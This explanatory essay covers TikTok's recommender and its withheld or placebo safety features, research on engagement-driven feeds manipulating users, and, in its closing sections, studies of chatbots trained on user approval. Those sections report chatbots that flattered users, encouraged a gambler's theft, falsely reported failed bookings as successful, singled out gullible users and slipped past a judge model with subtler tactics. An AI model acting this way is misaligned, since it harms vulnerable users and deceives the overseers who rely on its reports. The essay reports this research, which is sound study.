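
Companies routinely run tests like this, called backtests or A/B tests. Engineers give a change to most users, withhold it from a randomly chosen group, and compare the two groups. Withholding a safeguard in this way is also the most reliable way to find out whether it works.

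TikTok measured how much people used the app, which doesn't show whether the change protected them. For that, it would have had to compare how many distressing clips each group saw, or better, how people in each group felt. It is also hard to see why measuring use required holding back 15 million people. If a typical person's daily use differs from the average by about 100 minutes, which is a generous guess, holding back 150,000 people would be enough to measure a change in average use to within about half a minute a day. Holding back 15 million would narrow that to about three seconds. A company needs groups that large only to measure rare events, such as hospital admissions for self-harm.

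TikTok's own reviewers later reached a similar conclusion. They recommended holding back a much smaller share of users for less time, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*.

TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the app less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*). This denial is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the change, unless the change did not work.

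### One account's last two weeks

The document Bloomberg obtained was a 14-page review of the account of a 16-year-old boy from Long Island, New York, who died by suicide on 18 February 2022. TikTok had placed his account in the group without the safeguard on 25 January, 24 days earlier. The company wrote the review in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek journalists asked about teenagers' safety.

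The reviewers examined the 7,563 clips he saw in his final two weeks. They judged that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them, mainly the rules on suicide and self-harm. They wrote that the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

He saw about 540 clips a day, six times as many as the median donor in Zannettou and colleagues' sample. Nearly 400 of them were about sadness or personal struggles, roughly 50 broke the rules, and about one in six fell into neither group.

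The review shows that a real teenager's feed can become almost as concentrated as that of the Journal's sadness bot, which reached 93%. Even if TikTok had removed every clip that broke its rules, about four-fifths of the remaining clips would still have been about sadness or struggle.

The review does not show that the feed caused his death. The company reviewed his account because he had died, and it examined no other accounts for comparison. Other people in great distress may have had similar feeds and recovered, and some who died may have had ordinary ones. The review also cannot show whether the recommender drew him towards these clips or responded to despair he already felt, and both could have happened.

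The safeguard's effect on him is also uncertain. It might have cut the 73% to 20% or barely changed it. TikTok could estimate this by finding people in both groups whose feeds looked alike on 25 January and comparing what they saw over the next 24 days. With 15 million people held back, it would have plenty of matches.

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal questioned TikTok about the test that August, asking it to release the full review and explain why the group included minors. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to "invest significantly" in safety and in teams that remove rule-breaking content (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

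### Buttons, filters and resets

The 2022 change was meant to work without viewers doing anything, but TikTok also lets them change the feed themselves. They can press "Not Interested" on a clip, block clips with certain keywords, or reset their recommendations. A newer menu, "Manage Topics", lets them see more or less of 12 topics, but mental health isn't one of them.

Some people who have tried these tools say they barely help. Kailey Stephen-Lane, a 30-year-old with obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that pressing "Not Interested" no longer seemed to work on clips about her symptoms, and that she had to leave the app for a while. TikTok's own staff shared this worry. In a video of internal meetings that a North Carolina court unsealed in 2025, a trust and safety employee describes a user whose fitness searches lead to a feed full of disordered eating content, with no chance to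 remove it. TikTok told CBS News that the video took conversations out of context, from a time when staff were openly discussing how to make the platform safer (*TikTok employees raised concerns that app could be addictive*).

The reset, called Algo Refresh, ought to be the most powerful tool, because it is supposed to make the recommender treat the viewer as a newcomer. TikTok introduced it in March 2023. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges in an amended complaint that a court unsealed on 7 October 2026 that the reset lasted for only 200 clips, after which TikTok went back to using the person's earlier history.

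If that is right, the effect would be brief. The typical user in Luo and colleagues' Chinese study would get through 200 clips in less than an hour, and Zannettou and colleagues' median donor would take a little over two days. TikTok's ranking model may also resemble its sister app Douyin's model, which takes in up to 10,000 past clips. If so, once the old history returned, the 200 new clips would make up 2% of a full history.

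Even a permanent reset would clear the record of what someone watched but leave their habits unchanged. The Journal's sadness bot started with no history, and its feed had filled with clips about depression by the 224th clip. A viewer who resets the feed and then lingers on the same clips should expect something similar, though probably more slowly.

New York also alleges that in three tests in 2023, TikTok gave some users a version of Algo Refresh that looked normal but left their recommendations unchanged when they pressed the button. According to the state, TikTok assigned users to this version more than 19,000 times before the feature's launch, more than 28,000 times in April and more than 16,000 times in May. The total is over 63,000 assignments, although the same person could have been in more than one test. TikTok allegedly compared these users with people who got the working version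 to see how the reset affected time in the app and advertising revenue.

According to the complaint, staff called these "ghost" tests. Like a placebo in a drug trial, a dummy reset could show whether people stay longer because their clips have changed or because they feel in control. But patients in a drug trial agree to take part and know they may get the placebo, while New York alleges that TikTok didn't tell its users, some of them children. A TikTok product manager objected at the time that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". Another employee defended the method as a common way to test products.

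These are claims in a pending lawsuit, and TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. According to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, TikTok says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world, and that the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works.

### What safeguards have measurably changed

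Few measurements of safeguards exist, and most cover time in the app or people's impressions. One comes from internal TikTok documents quoted in Kentucky's 2024 lawsuit. Silicon's *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says* reports that a clerical error left the redacted passages readable.

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for minors. According to Kentucky's complaint, an internal experiment found that the limit's prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. Those averages mean that many teenagers were going well past the limit. The state also alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, and counted better press coverage as a sign of success. A TikTok spokesperson called it "highly irresponsible" to publish sealed material, and the company said it stood by its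 efforts to protect minors.

A time limit does not change which clips a person sees, but restricting content can. Researchers at Swansea University surveyed 5,294 social media users aged 16 to 84 about restrictions that platforms introduced in 2019 on posts about self-harm and suicide. Mansfield reports in *Social media bans for under-16s could have unintended consequences, researchers warn* that 34.9% said the restrictions had changed what they saw, and about half said the restrictions made social media feel safer. But 79.4% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. In interviews, people who had viewed self-harm content also worried that platforms would remove recovery stories along with harmful posts.

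The Swansea researchers found that warnings may work if they are specific. More than 90% of respondents said they would probably click through a general content warning, but only about 40% said they would click through one that mentioned self-harm. These figures are respondents' predictions, not observed behaviour. Warnings would also help only if the app paused for an answer, because clips on a full-screen feed start by themselves.

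The largest recent change followed a change in the law. In 2026, the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 10,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Its *Violence and social media* (2026) reports that 61% had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% a year earlier. The share reporting sexually violent content fell from 25% to 19%, and the share reporting fights between children fell from 55% to 51%.

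The new child-safety duties under Britain's Online Safety Act came into force in July 2025, between the two surveys. The charity says it can't establish whether the Act caused the fall, according to LBC's *Teens ‘will find ways around’ social media bans, expert warns*. Platforms, fashions in content and the pupils surveyed also changed over the year. In the same survey, 32% of teenagers said they had got past an online age check. The violence figures cover all social media, and a person who saw one violent clip counts the same as a person who saw hundreds, so a feed could become far less violent without changing them.

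### What regulators want changed

The European Commission has gone furthest in asking TikTok to change the recommender itself. It is investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In 2026, it published three sets of preliminary findings against the company.

The earliest findings, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The Commission found that TikTok keeps "rewarding" people with new clips through endless scrolling, which could put them on "autopilot". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this depiction "categorically false and entirely meritless". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*.

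The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a person interacts with clips about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows. The Commission thinks TikTok neither properly assessed this risk nor did enough to reduce it.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok's measures to vary recommendations don't do enough to reduce how often people see similar clips. The Commission also found that the recommender gives more weight to how long someone watches than to their express choice to see less of something. If so, when a viewer presses "Not Interested" on one sad clip and then lingers on the next, the software probably counts that as a preference for more. That would help to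 explain what Russell and Stephen-Lane told the Post.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over their feeds, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. All three sets of findings remain preliminary. TikTok can respond, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

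American states have mostly used the courts. In September 2026, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change the app for teenagers there. Meta has settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion, but $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and payments, which gives the states a reason to press those two companies. New York has also written a rule that, from 25 January 2027, will require the platforms it covers to get parental consent before showing people under 18 an algorithmically personalised feed.

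New York's rule would turn personalisation off for many children. The Commission would keep the feed but suggests changes to it, including no longer using watch time as a signal, relying more on people's stated preferences, making the controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

Dropping watch time would probably slow the recommender's learning a great deal, because someone who gets through 220 clips in an hour likes only about 11 of them. The recommender would no longer learn anything when the student lingers on sad clips at two in the morning without liking them. It would still learn from a teenager who likes such clips, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers did in their test.

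TikTok's leaked scoring formula also gave clips points for expected watch time. Even if TikTok ignored how long the student himself watches, it could still favor clips that keep people his age watching at that hour. His feed would be less personal, but the recommender would still choose clips for watch time. To change that, TikTok would have to give watch time less weight in the formula, which would probably reduce viewing time.

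To find out whether a redesigned feed is better, TikTok would have to leave some people on the old one for a while and compare the two. The reviewers' advice to hold back fewer people for less time would apply to that test too.

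## Does the feed find weaknesses or interests, and does it deepen them?

The European Commission objects to feeds that fill with clips about sadness and isolation, but a recommender can produce such a feed without having a category for either. Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who worked on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC in March 2026 that engineers don't pay much attention to what posts are about. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said, according to MyJoyOnline's republication of the BBC report.

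A clip's ID number is arbitrary, but its embedding reflects who watches it. When the student lingers on the workshop clip, he gets more of the clips its other viewers finish, though nobody at the company has labelled those clips sad or the student low. Kuaishou's system also processes a clip's speech and images, but its engineers still train it to predict responses rather than moods.

A company could search its records for depressed users and find none, even if its recommender's embeddings could identify them. Researchers could test whether they do by giving consenting users a depression questionnaire and training a simple model to predict their scores from their embeddings. Accurate predictions would mean that the embeddings contained information about who was depressed, even without a label for it.

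Ding said engineers relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts, and compared this to a car whose engine and brakes come from different teams. The arrangement suits clips that break a rule, but the workshop clip breaks none and does the carpenter no harm. Whether it is a bad clip to show depends on who is watching, and a moderator who sees only the clip can't judge that.

### When people watch what they don't want

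Meta's researchers wrote in an internal study obtained by the BBC that, because posts that outrage people draw so much engagement, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for money.

Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyze what happens when a platform relies on this assumption and its users act on impulse. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

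Their model splits a viewer into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each clip at once, and if the clip appeals to it, the viewer goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the model treats its preferences as the viewer's real ones.

Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while it is still interested.
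- W is the value of whatever the viewer would otherwise do with that time.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that a clip hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the viewer watches clips he wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. Then he has had enough, but he can leave only when a clip fails to hook him. He watches another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each costs him W, because he could have been doing something else. So on average:

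clips per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.95, and at first no clip hooks the impulsive self. The viewer watches 20 clips and gains 10 units of value. The platform then tries some changes:

| Feed | q | p | Clips per session | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 0.96 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
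| More moreish | 0.95 | 0.83 | 25 | 5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from 20 clips to 25. One makes the viewer better off and the other halves the value he gets, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, his sessions get longer until a visit leaves him worse off than not visiting, and then he stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where their net value to the viewer is zero. In this example, that happens at 30 clips.

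Clips that make a viewer want more can also be good clips. Suppose clips get better as p rises, so that v = 1.5 + 0.2p. The viewer is then best off when p is 0.5, with sessions of 21 clips worth 11 units, slightly more than he got from the original feed. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.93, giving sessions of nearly 34 clips that are again worth nothing to him.

The model precisely defines half of what makes something a susceptibility, which is that the person wouldn't endorse his own response. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that people differ in which foods, such as nuts, they can't stop eating. A clip about loneliness could likewise have a p of 0.9 for the student and 0.2 for the carpenter.

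The model is theoretical, though, with no data behind it. It also gives the viewer generous credit by assuming that his reflective self knows how much he loses on an average visit and stays away when he loses too much. The student, who opens the app each night meaning to watch for ten minutes, may not know this. The model also assumes that every clip comes from the same unchanging mix, so it doesn't cover a recommender that learns during the session.

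### Asking people what they wanted to see

The model predicts that engagement and people's stated wishes will agree for some kinds of content and diverge for others. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

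Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the platform for longer. For politics, the ranking seems to have selected tweets that people responded to but would rather not have seen.

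So engagement probably picks up mostly interests, but in some cases it picks up things people don't endorse. The Twitter test can't show whether sad clips are one of those cases, and its results may not carry over to video. It covered ten tweets per feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Survey answers can also be biased, because people may say they want what they think they ought to want.

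Milli and colleagues also simulated the remedy the Commission suggests to TikTok, relying more on stated preferences. They re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted and kept the top ten. This feed made readers happier than the engagement-based one did, and less angry, sad and anxious. But it also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and almost as much hostility towards that side as the engagement-based feed. The simulation may exaggerate this drawback because it chose from so few tweets.

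### Teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

Meta has studied something closer to the student's case. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document comparing what Instagram showed teenagers who regularly felt bad about their bodies after using it with what it showed others. The content compared included prominent displays of chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and posts about disordered eating.

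According to the longer version of the report in Deccan Chronicle, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then manually sampled what they had seen over three months. Such content made up 10.5% of what the 223 unhappiest teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the rest. A broader group of posts, which Meta classes under headings such as "Risky behavior" and "Suffering", made up 27% of what the unhappiest teenagers saw, compared with 13.6% for the rest.

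If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, the unhappy fifth saw about 43% of the body-focused ones. This is strong evidence that exposure and vulnerability are correlated in real teenagers, which tests with bot accounts could not show. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, went further, saying it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content.

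Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish whether such posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers sought them out. Their survey asked teenagers how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram, so the unhappy group could include both teenagers who were already vulnerable and teenagers whom the posts had upset. To separate them, Meta would have had to ask new users how they felt about their bodies before Instagram had shown them anything.

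The study is also relevant to Ding's comparison with brakes. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because it had built them to catch posts that break its rules. Its researchers said this was unsurprising because the company had only recently begun building a tool to detect potentially unsuitable content. A Meta spokesperson said the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows teenagers since July 2025.

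### Finding, amplifying and changing

Suppose the student's low mood began in March and his feed turned sad in April. The recommender may simply have detected his mood from the time he spent on sad clips and shown him more of them. It may also have amplified his exposure, to forty sad clips a day when he would have chosen five. And it may have changed him, so that by May he is lower, or more drawn to sad clips, than he would have been with a different feed.

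Calum, a 19-year-old, told the BBC that an algorithm had "radicalised" him from the age of 14 by showing him videos that outraged him, and that he came to hold racist and misogynistic views. He also said the videos reflected the anger he already felt at the people around him. We can't tell from his account whether he would have reached the same views without the feed.

There is good evidence that feeds find viewers' weaknesses or interests. Tests with bot accounts show that feeds serve more of what an account lingers on, and the Instagram figures are consistent with the same process in people. It is harder to show that feeds amplify these tendencies, because a viewer whose feed is full of a topic may have chosen that topic anyway. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more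 anger, sadness and anxiety. The Washington Post's finding that mental health clips are unusually hard to clear from a feed also suggests amplification, though it has the weaknesses already described.

Observers can easily overstate how much a feed deepens viewers' interests. Many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies, as Milli and colleagues recount, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them.

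### When changing the viewer pays

A recommender could change a person as a side effect, or it could learn to do so because that increases its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second possibility user tampering. It can arise when engineers build a recommender with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most total reward. If early recommendations can change what a user likes in ways that lead to more clicks later, the recommender can earn more reward by changing the user's tastes.

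One proposed test for whether a recommender exploits its influence on users is to imagine training the same software in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone's tastes. The real recommender is exploiting its influence if it would ever make a different recommendation from the imagined one in the same situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other post. Based on research into polarisation, the researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

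After training, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing what left-wing users liked, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom the recommender couldn't polarise, got the posts they had liked from the start.

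Showing the strong-left user right-wing posts can increase his total clicks only if the sequence is long enough. If the recommender shows him only left-wing posts, it can expect 12 clicks from 30 posts. If it first shows him eight right-wing posts, it loses about 2.4 clicks. The remaining 22 posts make up the loss if his chance of clicking rises from 40% to about 51%, and if it rises to 75%, the total is about 17 clicks. Over only ten posts, the same plan leaves two posts after the eight right-wing ones, so even at 75% the total is 2.3 clicks instead of 4. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would never show him a right-wing post.

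In the simulation, tampering earned little more reward than a simple policy that tried sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with the best one. Yet the recommender learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. This suggests that engineers can't count on a recommender to avoid manipulation just because an honest strategy earns about as much reward.

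Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied a more general version of the problem. A company's choice of recommender affects how its users' tastes change, even if the company doesn't intend it. The researchers represented each simulated user's taste as a compass bearing, and users value items that point the same way. All users start near 130 degrees. The simulation makes them more predictable near two other bearings, so a recommender can increase engagement by steering them there.

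Researchers trained a long-horizon recommender to maximise engagement over the whole sequence and a short-sighted one to maximise only the next response. The long-horizon version pushed nearly everyone's tastes to the same region. The researchers then also judged the items users had chosen by the tastes those users started with and by the tastes they would have developed if shown items at random.

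| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the people using it were choosing things that were worthless by their original standards. This would count as a success by ordinary engagement measures. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's tastes, though much less. Making recommenders short-sighted would therefore remove their incentive to change people's tastes, but they would still change them somewhat.

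Penalizing the long-horizon recommender for shifting viewers' tastes worked well in the simulation, but it cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. A company like Kuaishou, which rebuilt its system for gains of around 1%, would probably disagree.

These results show what could happen. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their setting highly abstracted, and they built in the assumption that opposing posts polarise people. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and based their model of how tastes change on an economic theory. They also say nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

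How far ahead real recommenders plan matters a great deal. TikTok's leaked formula was short-sighted, scoring each video by the responses expected to that video. But both papers describe a growing use of reinforcement learning, which can plan further ahead, at large platforms including YouTube and Facebook. A platform can also do this without such software. Companies run trials to find which ranking brings people back, and an engineer who keeps whichever weights do best after a month is selecting for results over a month. Since everyone gets the same weights, this couldn't produce a plan for one user like the one in the political simulation, but it could still favour weights that happen to change people in ways that keep them returning.

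### Do people actually change?

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) judge the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes to be mixed, although such terms suggest that the answer is already known. They also complain that almost every paper defines the terms differently. In a feedback loop, what a viewer does changes the feed, and the feed changes what the viewer does next. Studies that use bot accounts measure only how a viewer's actions change the feed.

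Experiments on people give different results depending on when researchers measure the effect. Milli and colleagues' participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents right after reading ranked tweets. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured between two weeks and three months into their experiment. The immediate reaction may fade, or it may be too small to show up in people's general attitudes. Such an experiment also can't detect the slower effect of creators learning to make what ranks well, which changes everyone's feed.

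Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed raised readers' anger by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average ranked tweet would make a reader angrier than about 61% of the recent tweets did, and sadder than about 54%. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a platform that wants people to return would make them feel good.

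Sadness rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to nothing, and happiness rose slightly more. But an average can hide differences in susceptibility. The rise in sadness could mean that every reader became very slightly sadder, or that one in twenty became sadder by 1.8 standard deviations and the rest didn't change. People worry about short-video feeds because of the second possibility, and testing it requires measuring how readers felt before they began.

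Experiments in which people give up social media test a bigger change. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, they find that people who stay away don't become less happy, and some become happier. This is consistent with viewers getting little value from their sessions on the feed. However, people who quit also lose contact with friends and gain time to sleep, so the result can't be attributed to the recommender. A more direct experiment would change only which clips people see. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kramer and colleagues as evidence that changing a feed's content can affect mood.

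The feed's effect is hard to reduce to a single number because the feed can also help people. ADHD clips first led Amy Russell to a diagnosis, so the recommender had detected something true about her, but it kept showing her the clips after she had stopped wanting them. Researchers who measured her mood in the month of the diagnosis might have concluded that the feed was helping her, and a year later they might have concluded the opposite. The student could have a similar experience if one of his late-night clips persuaded him to see a doctor and the next forty kept him awake.

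## Do other systems trained on people's reactions single out the susceptible?

Companies also adjust chatbots using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and some measure how long people keep chatting. If a feed can learn to show sad clips to one viewer and lathe restorations to another, a chatbot trained on approval might also learn to treat its users differently and to treat some of them badly.

### Training a chatbot on approval

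Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on language models, the software behind chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in almost every case, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings:

- A chatbot therapist talked to users about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft.
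- A booking assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, and got an error that the user couldn't see.
- An adviser answered users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A general chatbot answered political questions.

Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up from the user and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to reply more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

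At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to give them. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit said she was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. The booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, changed in the same way.

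### Two users in a hundred

Most real people would probably not thank a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who would reward harmful replies, and a group who wouldn't. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. A gameable user's profile might say that he tends to follow suggestions without questioning them, while the other group's profiles described independent people.

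When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that a smaller share would prevent this.

Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a sensible one 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. A system trained on these ratings scores highest by giving the harmful reply only to the gameable users.

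| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible with everyone | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Harmful with everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only about 1%, which a company could easily miss. But the training method may give gameable users' ratings more than their share of influence. In most runs, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, and the chatbot learned to imitate the top-rated sixteenth, or ten. About three of the 160 would be with gameable users. If those three gave the highest ratings, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the training examples.

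The chatbot could also learn to target gullible users from an unrelated trait. In another version, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility. A recommender can find the student's taste for sad clips in much the same way.

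In a harder version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. With targeting of this kind, people who aren't susceptible can get the harmful treatment too.

### Fixes that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in standard safety training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapist chatbot's harmful behaviour fell very little. But the chatbot scored better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

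The researchers also tried using a language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to replace false reports of successful bookings with a subtler tactic. The chatbot began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this.

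Public tests also failed to detect the targeting. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Such tests use general questions, and the chatbot behaved badly only with people who showed particular signs.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

No real person took part in the training. The researchers say repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems. They concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and users who took harmful advice then had a good experience. They argue the result matters as long as a few real users would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

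However, this argument supports only the claim that targeting can happen. The researchers decided who was gameable and, in most versions, gave the chatbot a reliable clue. Real people are less consistent. Someone might thank a chatbot for encouraging a bet on Friday and resent it on Saturday, as Amy Russell came to resent the ADHD clips that had once helped her. In a version where users' opening messages gave only faint clues, the chatbot struggled to tell the gameable users from the others after one message, but did so easily after a second exchange.

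Simulated users are nonetheless becoming more common. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of research suggesting that they are a promising way to optimise language models. If companies adopt this method, the simulated users' biases will shape the chatbots that real people talk to.

### Chatbots with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company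 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. Kleinberg and colleagues described this problem, in which a measure of what people respond to can't distinguish a better product from one that just makes people want more of it.

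The update is much weaker evidence of targeting. OpenAI describes a change in how the model treated users generally, which suggests it had found something that works on many people. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT recall facts about a user, made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI would have to compare the model's replies to different kinds of users to find out whether those who most wanted reassurance were flattered the most.

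Meta has trained chatbots on engagement for longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long trials on randomly chosen users. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per active user.

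Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, or would send another message within ten minutes. The second is an implicit signal, much like staying on a clip. They decided that neither prediction was safe to optimise directly. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them or wishes them good night, so training on it would reward flattery. The share of positive responses also varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict approval from the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. Meta used the two predictions only to help select training examples and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

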